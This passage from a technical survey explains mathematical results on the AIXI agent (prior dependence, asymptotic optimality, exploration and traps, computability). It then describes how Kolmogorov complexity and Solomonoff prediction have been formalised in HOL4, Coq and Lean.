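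The change of universal machine behind this is small by the usual measure. According to Leike and Hutter's table of translation lengths, running the original machine on the dogmatic one takes about −log₂ ε extra bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Adding 7 bits raises Solomonoff's bound on the expected total squared error of prediction by about 2.4. The same 7 bits can determine every action AIXI takes, so no theorem can similarly limit how much a change of machine affects its behavior.

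The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem. Because of discounting, the score depends almost entirely on a finite number of early steps, and a lookup table can store what the worst possible policy does in those steps. That table is a computable policy, so some dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow it. AIXI built on one universal machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is defined with another. For a suitable choice of machine, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. This cannot happen if AIXI's horizon is a single step, because a threat about the future then does not affect its choices.

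A second construction works for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's binary actions wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the agent's choices don't affect what it should expect, and every policy is optimal.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred weighting of universal machines from how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. One could instead require short translations to and from a reference machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Its optimality theorem is true for each machine, but means little until someone has defended the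 choice of machine.

### Weak, in-mean and strong asymptotic optimality

One criterion that does not depend on the prior is whether the agent eventually acts as well as possible in every environment of the class. The gap at step t, V*_μ(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t), is how much better the agent could do from that point on. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to go to zero with probability one. Optimality in mean requires the expected gap to go to zero. Weak optimality requires only that the average of the gaps so far goes to zero with probability one.

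An agent with a gap of ½ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no gap at other steps, is weakly optimal but meets neither of the other standards. An agent whose gap is ½ at step t with independent probability 1/t, like the unreliable predictor in the discussion of Solomonoff's proof, is optimal in mean but not strongly optimal. Optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality either. A counterexample divides time into blocks, each as long as all the earlier ones combined. The agent has a gap of ½ throughout block k with independent probability 1/k, and no gap otherwise. Its expected gap goes to zero, but blocks with a gap keep occurring, and each one raises the average gap again.

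AIXI meets none of these standards. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010, disproving a conjecture of Hutter's. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of the cause. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns probability ½ to this step never coming. With a discount of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. Suppose the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the second action will ever give a reward is now 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore never tries it again, even if the rewards begin at step 200. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. His general proof constructs a computable environment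 in which AIXI has a gap of exactly ½ at every step from some point on.

Asymptotic optimality therefore requires more exploration than is Bayes-optimal. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally acts like AIXI. When the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in exceeds a threshold, it explores for a whole effective horizon. The threshold falls over time. BayesExp is weakly optimal if the horizon grows more slowly than time. Otherwise the exploration phases would take up a fixed share of its time and keep its average performance below optimal.

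Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and draws again. If the sampled environment is too optimistic, rewards are lower than it predicts and its weight falls. If it is too pessimistic, the agent may learn nothing, but it will sometimes sample the true environment and find that rewards are better than predicted. In a random environment, bad luck can look like evidence of a bad hypothesis, so Leike proves optimality in mean by a different method, which needs no condition on how the horizon grows. Leike also gives a counterexample to strong optimality, in which the agent starts a hopeless two-step excursion infinitely often and continues when it should turn back. With a discount of 0.9, its value is at least 0.045 below optimal each time.

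Leike's thesis leaves open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter call it weakly optimal, citing the earlier paper on this agent by Leike and colleagues. According to the thesis, neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other.

Published claims about strong optimality have also been imprecise. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports that no strongly optimal agent exists for any reasonable discount, and Leike and Hutter list the property as simply "impossible". Leike points out in his thesis that the proof covers only deterministic policies. This restriction matters because a deterministic agent either explores at a given step or does not, and it has to keep exploring, so it keeps producing gaps. A randomising agent can explore with probability 1/t, which goes to zero although the exploration never ends.

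Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this freedom to build Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. For every length m, Inq finds the m-step expedition with the highest expected information gain. It takes the next action of that expedition with probability proportional to that gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)). It also considers expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago, and the caps for all these expeditions add up to 1. Inq never commits to an expedition, so completing one of m steps takes m separate random decisions.

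As in Solomonoff's theorem, the proof depends on a total being finite, here the amount Inq can learn, which is limited by the finite entropy of its prior. The probability of exploring therefore goes to zero with probability one. By then, even the most informative expedition would reveal almost nothing new, and neither would any other plan of the same length. The mixture therefore predicts the results of every m-step plan accurately, including plans Inq will not follow. If the horizon is bounded, some fixed m covers nearly all the value, so the plan the mixture rates highest is close to optimal.

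The last step fails when the horizon grows, because accuracy for each fixed m does not imply accuracy for an m that keeps increasing. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal over all computable environments in that case. Their proof uses weights that decrease slightly faster than the usual 2^−K(ν) to keep the entropy finite. Inq is not computable, and Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in this setting.

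### Exploration and traps

All these standards compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. Suppose an agent destroys itself at the first step and gets 0 forever after, whatever it does. The best policy from that position also gets 0, so the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal.

The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues proves that a strongly optimal agent must keep trying every available action in any situation that it meets infinitely often and that a program can recognise. The proof assumes that the value in the true environment never approaches 1, the value of perfect rewards forever. This is called the No Heaven assumption. Suppose that the agent tries some action in such a situation only five times. There is a second computable environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth try, which brings a reward of 1 forever. The agent's experience is the same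 in both environments, so it never makes the sixth try in the second one either. Yet each time the situation comes up there, a sixth try would be worth 1, while the agent's own policy is worth less by at least a fixed amount. This gap never closes, which contradicts strong optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of tries, so the agent must try the action infinitely often. An induction on length extends the result to every computable plan of several steps.

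Some of those plans can destroy the agent. Suppose a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε. The agent carries out the plan infinitely often, and its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01 and a thousand attempts, that is about 0.00004. So with probability one, either the agent is eventually destroyed or such situations stop arising. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if the situation recurs with a positive long-run frequency. The authors add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this way, even without the No Heaven assumption.

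Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. The mathematics does not depend on this interpretation. The theorem holds for every event, not only destruction, and opportunities for destruction might also disappear because the world has become safer. Cohen and colleagues concede that "incapacitated" would be the wrong word for a chess program that cannot harm itself. The theorem also gives no date for either outcome. Still, the result makes it hard to regard asymptotic optimality as a sensible goal for an agent in a dangerous world, and AIXI's tendency to stop exploring begins to look prudent.

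One response is to accept a weaker guarantee. The same paper introduces Mentee, an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring, provided that its horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among its hypotheses. Another response is to exclude environments with traps. Leike considers regret, the total reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy. If one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which, no agent can guarantee that it will avoid regret that grows in proportion to time. But if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discount meets certain conditions, the regret per step of any agent that is optimal in mean goes to zero. With a fixed horizon, the recovery condition is demanding because the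 agent has to be able to recover faster and faster.

### How uncomputable is AIXI?

AIXI is not computable, but there are degrees of uncomputability. A function is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, even if nobody can tell when the guesses are close. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer can't approximate a function that isn't.

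They find two obstacles. One arises when two actions have exactly the same value. Either will do, but a program that only has improving estimates can never be sure that the values are equal, so its choice may flip back and forth forever. Settling for an ε-optimal action, one whose value is within ε of the best, removes this problem. The program can keep its current choice until the estimates put another action ahead by a clear margin, and eventually it stops switching.

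The other obstacle is that the nested formula leaves out programs that stop producing output, so with an infinite lifetime it involves the probability that the environment never stops. This means that on some universal machines even ε-optimal AIXI is not limit computable. Adding up rewards step by step instead makes ε-optimal AIXI limit computable.

For exactly optimal AIXI with an infinite lifetime, the listed bounds prove the paper's summary claim that AIXI "is not limit computable" only under the nested definition and for a specific universal machine. Under the step-by-step definition, they prove that AIXI is uncomputable and at most one level above the limit-computable functions, which leaves open whether it is limit computable. When the agent knows a computable environment in advance, an ε-optimal policy is computable, so the difficulty comes from the mixture.

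Hutter also proposed a fully computable variant, AIXItl. It searches all proofs up to a certain length for ones showing that a program never overstates the value of its own policy, then follows the verified program that reports the highest value. Leike shows that AIXItl fails on another contrived machine. This machine first spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and reports an impossibly high value if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one and behaves like a normal machine. But by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program and has none to follow.

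### Other agents, and an agent's place in its world

Every positive theorem so far assumes that the true environment is in the agent's class. This assumption fails even for the class of everything computable when the environment contains another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. Enlarging the class makes its Bayes-optimal agents harder to compute, so they fall outside it too. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains its own Bayes-optimal agents.

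Leike's thesis solves it with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if that program consults the oracle itself. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above ½, then does the opposite. No fixed answer is right, but the oracle may randomise when the probability is exactly ½, so a fair coin toss makes everything consistent. The resulting class is limit computable. Agents that use Thompson sampling over it converge to ε-Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment that they share. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, but the outcome can still be bad for all of them. In 2025 Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor published an expanded treatment for a broad range of games, which has since needed an erratum.

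AIXI also treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it models. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines a variant that applies the universal distribution to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. The usual guarantee does not carry over automatically, because dominance requires the combined process of environment and policy to be in the class, and the agent's uncomputable policy may keep that process out. Even if the agent does learn to predict itself, it has to evaluate any action it is now sure it never takes by using whichever hypotheses still predicted that action, and these may describe the rest of the world badly.

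Wyeth and Hutter's work on value under ignorance returns to the probability that a semimeasure loses. This loss is usually read as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it can equally well be read as ignorance of what comes next, and they calculate value with a Choquet integral, a form of expectation for incomplete probabilities. In effect, the integral assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative, that continuation gives zero reward, and the standard step-by-step value is a special case. Suppose instead that rewards range from −1 to 1, and an action gives a reward of 0.6 with probability ½ while the other ½ is missing. The action is worth 0.3 if death counts as 0, but −0.2 under ignorance. An agent offered a certain 0.2 instead would choose the action on the first reading and the certain 0.2 on the second.

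| Theorem | Main assumptions | What it does not promise |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI is Bayes-optimal and has the top Legg-Hutter score | One fixed universal machine; a discount with a finite sum | Success in the actual environment, or a high score on another machine |
| AIXI learns the value of its own policy | True environment in the class | Knowledge of actions it does not take |
| AIXI is Pareto optimal | Every environment has a positive weight | Any advantage over other policies |
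| Self-optimising theorem | Some policies approach the best value in every environment, along the same history | Convergence over all computable environments |
| Dogmatic prior | A computable policy worth more than ε; free choice of universal machine | That a natural machine would have this effect |
| BayesExp is weakly optimal | Horizon grows more slowly than time | An end to bad steps, or safety |
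| Thompson sampling is optimal in mean | True environment in a countable class | Strong optimality, or safety |
| Inq is strongly optimal | Bounded horizon; finite-entropy prior; randomised actions | Computability, speed or safety |
| Asymptotically optimal agents are destroyed or incapacitated | Value never approaches 1; weak or strong optimality | A date, or that losing the opportunity for destruction is harmful |
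| ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable | Value adds up rewards step by step | Any sign that the current guess is close |
| Thompson samplers reach ε-Nash equilibria | A class built with a reflective oracle | A good outcome for the agents |

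## How was Kolmogorov complexity first machine-checked?

Solomonoff's mixture and AIXI usually weight each hypothesis by its Kolmogorov complexity, so a machine-checked version of either theory has to start with that concept. Carpenter Catt and Norrish (2021) formalised it in HOL4 in *On the formalisation of Kolmogorov complexity*, to their knowledge the first formalisation in any proof assistant. The paper became a chapter of Catt's thesis, in which Catt describes the eventual goal as checking theorems about intelligent agents, including AIXI.

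### Programs as λ-terms

Kolmogorov complexity is defined in terms of programs, and HOL4's own functions can't serve as those programs because many of them are uncomputable. Catt and Norrish therefore needed a model of computation inside HOL4. They used an existing library from Norrish's *Mechanised Computability Theory*, built on the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function.

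A λ-calculus program, or λ-term, is a variable, an application of one term to another, or a function definition such as λx.x, which returns its input. Running a program means substituting arguments for variables until no substitution is left, though some programs never reach that point. Numbers are functions too. For example, 3 is the function that takes z and s and applies s to z three times.

Norrish gives every program a number. A variable with index i gets 3i, a function definition whose body has number m gets 3m + 2, and an application gets 3p + 1, where p encodes the numbers of its two parts. The program λx.x, whose only variable has index 0, is therefore program number 2. The function Φ takes a program number f and an input x, and runs program f on x. Its result is `SOME y` if the program finishes with output y, and `NONE` if it runs forever. If a program finishes with something that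 isn't a number, Φ counts the output as 0.

Norrish also constructed a universal machine, a λ-term that computes Φ, and proved that the λ-calculus computes the same functions as another standard model, the recursive functions. A mistake in either model's definition would probably have made this proof fail, so the proof is some evidence that both definitions are correct.

Since complexity concerns strings of bits, Catt and Norrish also needed a translation between strings and numbers. Their encoding matches the numbers 0 to 6 with the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 10, 01 and 11, and continues so that every string has its own number. Ordinary binary is unsuitable because 1, 01 and 001 all stand for the same number.

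### Strings with no program, and universal machines

A particular machine may have no program that outputs a string x, in which case no shortest program exists to define K(x). Catt and Norrish handle this with an option type, whose values are `SOME k` for a number k, or `NONE`. If no program outputs a string, its complexity is `NONE`, which stands for infinity.

Carrying the option through every inequality would be awkward, so they define a second version, K_U(x), which strips off the `SOME` and leaves a plain number. HOL4 functions must return a value for every input, so K_U(x) is still a number when x has no program on U, but the definition leaves that number unspecified. The simpler version is useful only for machines that can output every string, and Catt and Norrish prove that universal machines can. Their condition for being universal is

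$$\text{univM}(U):\quad \text{for every } f \text{ there is a string } g \text{ such that } U(gx)=\Phi_f(x)\text{ for all }x.$$

For any program f, there is a prefix g that makes U behave on gx as f does on x. If f runs forever on x, U must also run forever on gx.

This is essentially the condition that Solomonoff used in 1964, but some machines that can reasonably be called universal fail it. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, describe a machine that accepts only programs of even length. Padding a program to an even length adds at most two bits, so the machine's complexities can still be within a constant of the best possible. But the machine cannot imitate a program that halts on every input. To do so, it would have to accept the prefix g followed by any string, including strings that make the total length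 odd.

For plain complexity, the restriction is harmless, because Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every machine that is optimal up to a constant, some machine with the prefix property has exactly the same complexity function. A program that begins with a long enough run of zeros is never the shortest for its output, because one could describe the run more briefly. The proof can therefore reassign all such programs to a universal machine without changing any string's complexity.

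### Invariance and uncomputability

The invariance theorem is the reason that K is worth defining at all. If U satisfies univM and V is any computable machine, then

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c\quad\text{for all }x,$$

where c depends on U and V but not on x. To prove it, take V's shortest program for x and put in front of it the prefix g that makes U imitate V. The result is a program for x on U, and c is the length of g. The bound runs in one direction only, since V may be a poor machine that needs very long programs. If V is universal too, swapping the machines gives the other direction.

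The theorem puts no limit on the constant c. Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. According to Bauwens and colleagues, some universal machines give every string an even complexity and others an odd one, so the exact value for a single string means little.

The proof that K is uncomputable uses the Berry paradox, which concerns "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". That phrase has eighteen syllables, so it seems to name the integer after all. Suppose a program could compute K. Another program could then take a number m, go through the strings in order, and output the first one with complexity at least m. But m and this fixed program together describe that string, so its complexity is at most ℓ(m) + c, where ℓ(m) is the length of m as a string. It follows that

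$$m\le \ell(m)+c\quad\text{for every }m,$$

which is impossible because ℓ(m) grows only as fast as the logarithm of m. If c were 100, for example, the inequality would already fail at m = 107, where ℓ(m) is 6. About a third of the HOL4 script for this theorem consists of proofs that ℓ behaves like a logarithm, which a textbook would take for granted.

### Plain and prefix-free machines

For results about several strings at once, Catt and Norrish specify the machine's input format exactly. To mark where a string ends, they write a 1 for each of its bits, then a 0, then the string itself, so 101 becomes 1110101. Their plain machine reads extra information x and a program number i, both in this format, followed by unencoded data y. It runs program i on x and y, and gives no output for an input of any other form. If x is empty, a 10-bit i and a 100-bit y make an input of 1 + 21 + 100 = 122 bits.

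The prefix-free machine uses the same layout but passes program i to an interpreter instead of running it directly. The interpreter ensures that no halting input is the beginning of another. If program i already has this property, the interpreter leaves its behavior unchanged. Catt and Norrish took the construction from a textbook and proved in HOL4 that the set of inputs on which the whole machine halts is prefix-free.

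No prefix-free machine can satisfy univM. To imitate the program that copies its input, a univM machine must halt on g and on every longer string that begins with g, which a prefix-free machine cannot do. Catt states the invariance and uncomputability theorems for univM machines, so they are theorems about plain complexity. Similar arguments work for prefix complexity, which supplies the weights in Solomonoff's mixture, but those theorems need separate machine-checked proofs.

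Most of the inequalities have the same kind of proof. For instance, the concatenation of two strings is no more complex than the pair, up to a constant, because a fixed program can split the pair and join the parts. That explanation is enough for a proof on paper, but in HOL4 someone has to write the splitting and joining as λ-terms or recursive functions and prove that they work.

One inequality comes out weaker than its textbook counterpart. For the plain machine, Catt and Norrish prove

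$$K(\text{pair}(x,y))\le K(x)+K(y\mid x)+2|x|+c,$$

where K(y | x) is the complexity of y when the machine also receives x, and |x| is the length of x. The usual extra term is only logarithmic. Here it is 2,000 bits for a string of 1,000 bits, which is so generous that the bound would hold without K(x). A program could simply contain x in the marked format, at a cost of 2,001 bits, followed by a program for y. Catt's thesis describes a more compact format that needs only 1,019 bits for such a string, but the development uses the simpler one throughout.

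### The Kraft inequality

According to the Kraft inequality, the weights 2^−n of the strings in any prefix-free set, where n is a string's length, add up to at most 1, as Solomonoff's weights must. For the set {1, 01, 001, 0001, 00001}, the sum is

$$\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\frac1{16}+\frac1{32}=\frac{31}{32}.$$

The proof maps each string to the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with that string. The string 1 gets the interval from 1/2 to 1, 01 gets 1/4 to 1/2, and so on. A string of length n has an interval of length 2^−n. Two intervals overlap only if one string begins with the other, so the intervals for a prefix-free set are all separate and must fit together between 0 and 1. In the example, only the interval from 0 to 1/32 is left over, and it belongs to 00000.

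For an infinite set, Catt and Norrish avoid limits by proving that, for every n, the sum over all its strings shorter than n is at most 1. Applied to the programs on which the prefix-free machine halts, this gives what they call the Kolmogorov-Kraft inequality. The HOL4 statement sums the weights of programs, not of the strings they output. Bounding the sum of 2^−K(x) over all strings x takes one more short step, showing that different strings have different shortest programs.

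They also prove the converse for finite lists of lengths. If the lengths satisfy the inequality, some prefix-free code has exactly those lengths. The proof builds a binary tree and puts each new code word in the leftmost place where it fits. This rule ensures that no two gaps in the tree ever have the same size. The gaps smaller than 2^−n therefore add up to less than 2^−n, so if at least 2^−n of space remains, some single gap is big enough for a word of length n. Catt's example gives the five vowels four-bit codes and the 21 consonants five-bit codes, and the sum is again 31/32. A is 0000, Z is 11110, and only 11111 is unused.

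### The cost in HOL4, and the work left undone

| Part of the HOL4 development | Lines |
|---|---|
| Background on strings and numbers | 1,250 |
| Kraft inequality, both directions | 2,031 |
| Definitions and invariance theorem | 254 |
| Uncomputability | 528 |
| Inequalities for plain complexity | 822 |
| Inequalities for prefix complexity | 929 |

The formalization is 5,814 lines long, on top of Norrish's library. The invariance theorem, which underlies the whole subject, took very few lines, while facts that Catt calls "trivialities" took more than a fifth of the total. Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty. Catt describes the Kraft proofs as fairly straightforward despite their length, and the inequalities as the most involved part.

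Catt and Norrish left several results for later work, including the harder inequalities for prefix complexity, the relationship between complexity and Shannon entropy, and everything about Solomonoff's distribution. Their development contains no theorem about agents. It also does not prove that a program can approximate K from above, which Solomonoff's theory needs to make the weights 2^−K(ν) lower semicomputable. Nor does it include a computable version of the converse Kraft theorem, in which a program assigns code words as it receives an endless list of lengths. Catt and Norrish expected that version to let them prove a bound for prediction by minimum description length.

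### Assuming Church's thesis in Coq

In the same year, Lauermann's (2021) bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, *A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory*, took a different approach that needs no λ-terms. Coq's logic is constructive, so proving that something exists requires a way to construct it. A computer can therefore run any function from numbers to numbers that is defined in Coq without extra axioms. Synthetic computability theory uses this fact by treating Coq's functions as the computable functions.

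Kolmogorov complexity still requires programs that have lengths. Lauermann assumes a function φ that runs code c on input x for s steps and returns a result if the code has finished, or nothing if it hasn't. Lauermann also assumes Church's thesis as an axiom, so that every Coq function from numbers to numbers has a code that φ can run. To get a program for some task, one writes an ordinary Coq function and applies the axiom.

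Forster (2020) explains in *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* that this axiom contradicts classical mathematics. Classically, one can define the function that determines whether a program halts, and the axiom would provide a program that computes it, which is impossible. Forster thinks the contradiction probably arises only when classical logic is combined with some form of the axiom of choice. Other researchers had proved the axiom consistent with a related constructive type theory, but Lauermann notes that an explicit proof for Coq itself was still missing in 2021.

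Lauermann defines Kolmogorov complexity as a relation between a string and a number, because a Coq function that returned the complexity of a string would be computable under the axiom, and complexity is not computable. Lauermann also cannot prove in the usual way that every string has a complexity, because finding the shortest program would require deciding which programs halt. Lauermann instead proves the weaker statement that no string lacks one.

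This is a problem for the Berry argument, which needs an actual string of complexity at least m for every m. Lauermann solves it by assuming Markov's principle: if a yes-or-no test can't fail for every number, then some number passes it. The idea is that a search through the numbers would eventually find one. A year later, Forster, Kunze and Lauermann (2022) eliminated the need for Markov's principle in *Synthetic Kolmogorov Complexity in Coq*, making all the paper's results fully constructive.

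The Coq work also covers theorems missing from the HOL4 development. A number is non-random if some program shorter than its binary form outputs it. A program can list all the non-random numbers by running every program for longer and longer. But no program can list infinitely many random ones, because "the first number on the list with more than m bits" would be a short description of a random number. Lauermann concludes that no program can decide which numbers are random.

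A harder theorem, due to Martin Kummer, is that at least some fixed fraction of the numbers of each length are random. Lauermann's proof takes 902 of the development's 3,022 lines and assumes both Church's thesis and the law of excluded middle. In 2021 nobody had shown that these two assumptions are consistent in Coq, and if they were inconsistent, the proof would establish nothing. Lauermann expected that further work could remove the assumption of excluded middle.

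### What each approach makes easier

The uncomputability proof takes 176 lines in Coq and 528 in HOL4, but Coq's real advantage is somewhat smaller. Lauermann assumes as an axiom that there is an encoding of numbers as strings like the one Catt and Norrish constructed, and cites their HOL4 proofs as a reason to believe it exists. The Coq thesis also leaves out conditional complexity, prefix-free machines and the Kraft inequality. By Lauermann's count, λ-terms make up only about 200 lines of the HOL4 development, not including the proofs about them.

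The synthetic approach helps more when the programs are more complex. Kummer's proof relies on an elaborate program that lists non-random numbers until only random ones can be left. Lauermann thinks that writing this program in the λ-calculus would be extremely intricate, and that the proof would probably be impractical without Church's thesis.

For theorems about prediction and agents, the HOL4 approach looks like the better foundation. These theorems involve averages over infinite sequences, and the usual theory of such averages freely uses classical logic and the axiom of choice. This theory is compatible with computability in HOL4, where the computable functions are only some of the functions. If one assumes Church's thesis, the two may contradict each other, and one would have to rebuild the probability theory constructively or keep it separate from the computability results.

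Work on both lines continues. In their talk *Exploring randomness computably*, Trucchi, Kirst and Forster (2025) announced plans to extend the synthetic development to prefix complexity and random infinite sequences. Milovanov (2026) proved the invariance and uncomputability theorems for plain complexity in Lean, using Mathlib's theory of computable functions.

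## Has Solomonoff prediction been machine-checked?

Solomonoff prediction has probably been machine-checked in Lean, though the public summary of the work doesn't state the exact theorem. Alexey Milovanov, who researches Kolmogorov complexity, has built a Lean library for the subject. Its November 2026 README appears on Reservoir, Lean's public package index. Reservoir's *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* lists "Solomonoff induction" among the formalized results but gives no theorem name, hypotheses or bound. It is more specific about a related predictor that uses the single best hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them, as Solomonoff's does.

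### From plain complexity to semimeasures

Milovanov (2026) announced the library in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* on February 23, 2026. At that point it covered only plain complexity and had nothing on probability. It contained the invariance and uncomputability theorems, a few basic inequalities, and a proof that some strings have no description shorter than themselves.

By late June, *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* had most of what is needed for a theorem about prediction. Its README on Reservoir from that month lists prefix machines, lower semicomputable semimeasures, mixtures and lemmas about dominance. Catt and Norrish's HOL4 development has prefix machines but no semimeasures.

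The June version also had tools for the computable converse of the Kraft inequality, which Catt and Norrish had left for later. In the computable converse, a program must assign each code word before it sees the next length. If the requested lengths are 2, 1 and 3, it can answer 00, then 1, then 010. Sorting the lengths first is possible only if the list is finite.

The June README describes this layer as under development and does not claim a finished version of the coding theorem. That theorem relates two measures of simplicity by showing that a prefix machine running on random coin flips outputs x with probability 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor. Solomonoff's theorem could be proved without it because the proof needs only dominance.

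The library's version numbers do not reliably indicate its contents. Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026), the package's release page, lists version 0.2.0 for Lean 4.33.1 on September 17, version 0.3.0 for the older Lean 4.28 on September 28, and another 0.2.0 for Lean 4.35 on November 15. A citation to a theorem in "version 0.2.0" therefore needs a date to identify the release. The page has no build results for any release and refers readers to the repository's automated checks.

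### Partial functions, infinite values and constants

Milovanov's library resembles the HOL4 development more than the synthetic one in Coq, so it can use classical probability theory freely.

In the library, a decompressor is a machine that turns programs into outputs. The library represents it as a partial function, which may have no value for some inputs. Mathlib's type for such values is `Part`. A `Part` value consists of the statement that the run finishes and a result that one can extract only with a proof of that statement. A computable function can return such a value even if no program can tell whether the run finishes. With an option type, a computable function would have to return either a result or `NONE`, and would therefore decide whether the run finishes.

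Many of the results use number systems that include infinity. If complexity is a natural number or ∞, a string with no program has complexity ∞. The inequality K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c is then true even when V cannot output x, so the two versions of K needed in HOL4 are unnecessary.

Semimeasures take values in the non-negative real numbers together with ∞. Every infinite sum of such numbers has a value, so one can define the mixture ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x) first and prove later that it is at most 1. But this system has no negative numbers, so Lean evaluates 0.2 − 0.7 as 0. If someone wrote the prediction error as ξ − μ, its square would count overestimates and ignore underestimates. Lean's kernel would still accept a proof of the resulting theorem, but the theorem would be weaker than Solomonoff's. A faithful statement has to convert the probabilities to ordinary real numbers before subtracting, or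 measure the difference in both directions.

Most of the library's theorems hold up to a constant, as is usual in the field. The constant is added to a complexity or multiplied by a probability, which are equivalent because a factor of 8 in probability corresponds to 3 bits of complexity. Informal notation such as O(1) leaves readers to infer what the constant may depend on, but in Lean this has to be written out. The invariance theorem, for example, states that there is a single c such that K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x. If c could depend on x, the statement would be trivial for any two machines that can output every string, because c could be as large as K_U(x).

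### Which Solomonoff theorem?

Solomonoff's theorem has several correct versions, and a library could reasonably list any of them as "Solomonoff induction". Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, gives one that suits a library built on dominance. Let P be a computable measure, and let M be any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. Then for each bit b,

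$$\sum_x P(x)\,\big(P(b\mid x)-M(b\mid x)\big)^2 = O(K(P)).$$

The sum runs over all finite strings x. Since P(x) is the probability that the data begin with x, the sum equals the expected total squared error.

| | Theorem for the weighted mixture | Milovanov's version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Computable measure | Computable measure whose values are all fractions |
| Predictor | Mixture with weights 2^−K(ν) | Any universal semimeasure |
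| Bound on expected total squared error | (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) | Unspecified constant times K(P) |
| Convergence | With probability one | With probability one |

The restriction to fractions excludes, for example, a coin that lands heads with probability 1/√2. A program can calculate that number to any accuracy but cannot output it exactly as a fraction. The restriction makes "computable" simple to define, since the program just prints the answer, but a formal theorem with this restriction covers fewer sources.

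Because M is a semimeasure, its probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1, so an accurate estimate for one bit does not guarantee an accurate estimate for the other. If the source is a fair coin and M gives 1 a probability of 0.5 and 0 a probability of 0.3, the squared error is zero for 1 and 0.04 for 0. Milovanov therefore states the theorem separately for each bit. A Lean theorem about only one bit would need a second theorem to cover the other.

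Allowing M to be any universal semimeasure raises the bound, as the coin-flip construction does. If M can be up to 1,024 times smaller than the weighted mixture, the bound for a source of 100 bits rises from 34.7 to 38.1. If the theorem leaves that factor unspecified, it still proves that the total is finite but gives no figure for the bound.

A machine-checked version could also stop at the finite sum or go on to prove convergence with probability one, which Hutter and Muchnik describe as Solomonoff's central result.

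The README's entry is compatible with all of these choices. It shows that the library includes a development of Solomonoff induction, and Milovanov's papers give the informal theorem correctly, so a badly wrong formal statement is unlikely. But anyone who wants to derive a numerical error bound from the Lean theorem has to check the constants in its statement.

The README also lists "Solomonoff prediction of selected bits", the harder problem of predicting a sequence in which only some bits follow a computable rule. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it, while the rest are arbitrary.

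### Predicting with the single best hypothesis

Milovanov's other predictor considers every computable measure Q and gives it a score based on the data x so far:

$$3K(Q)-\log_2 Q(x).$$

It chooses the Q with the lowest score and uses Q's probability for the next bit. Describing the hypothesis takes K(Q) bits, and describing the data with its help takes about −log₂ Q(x) bits. Together these form a two-part description of x, and choosing the shortest such description is the minimum description length principle. The score also includes another 2K(Q) as an extra penalty for complex hypotheses.

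Suppose there are two hypotheses, a fair coin with K = 5 and "always 1" with K = 8, and the data are all 1s. The coin's score starts at 15 and rises by 1 with each bit, because the coin gives each bit a probability of ½. The score of "always 1" stays at 24, because it gives the data a probability of 1. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the prediction of a mixture with weights 2^−5 and 2^−8.

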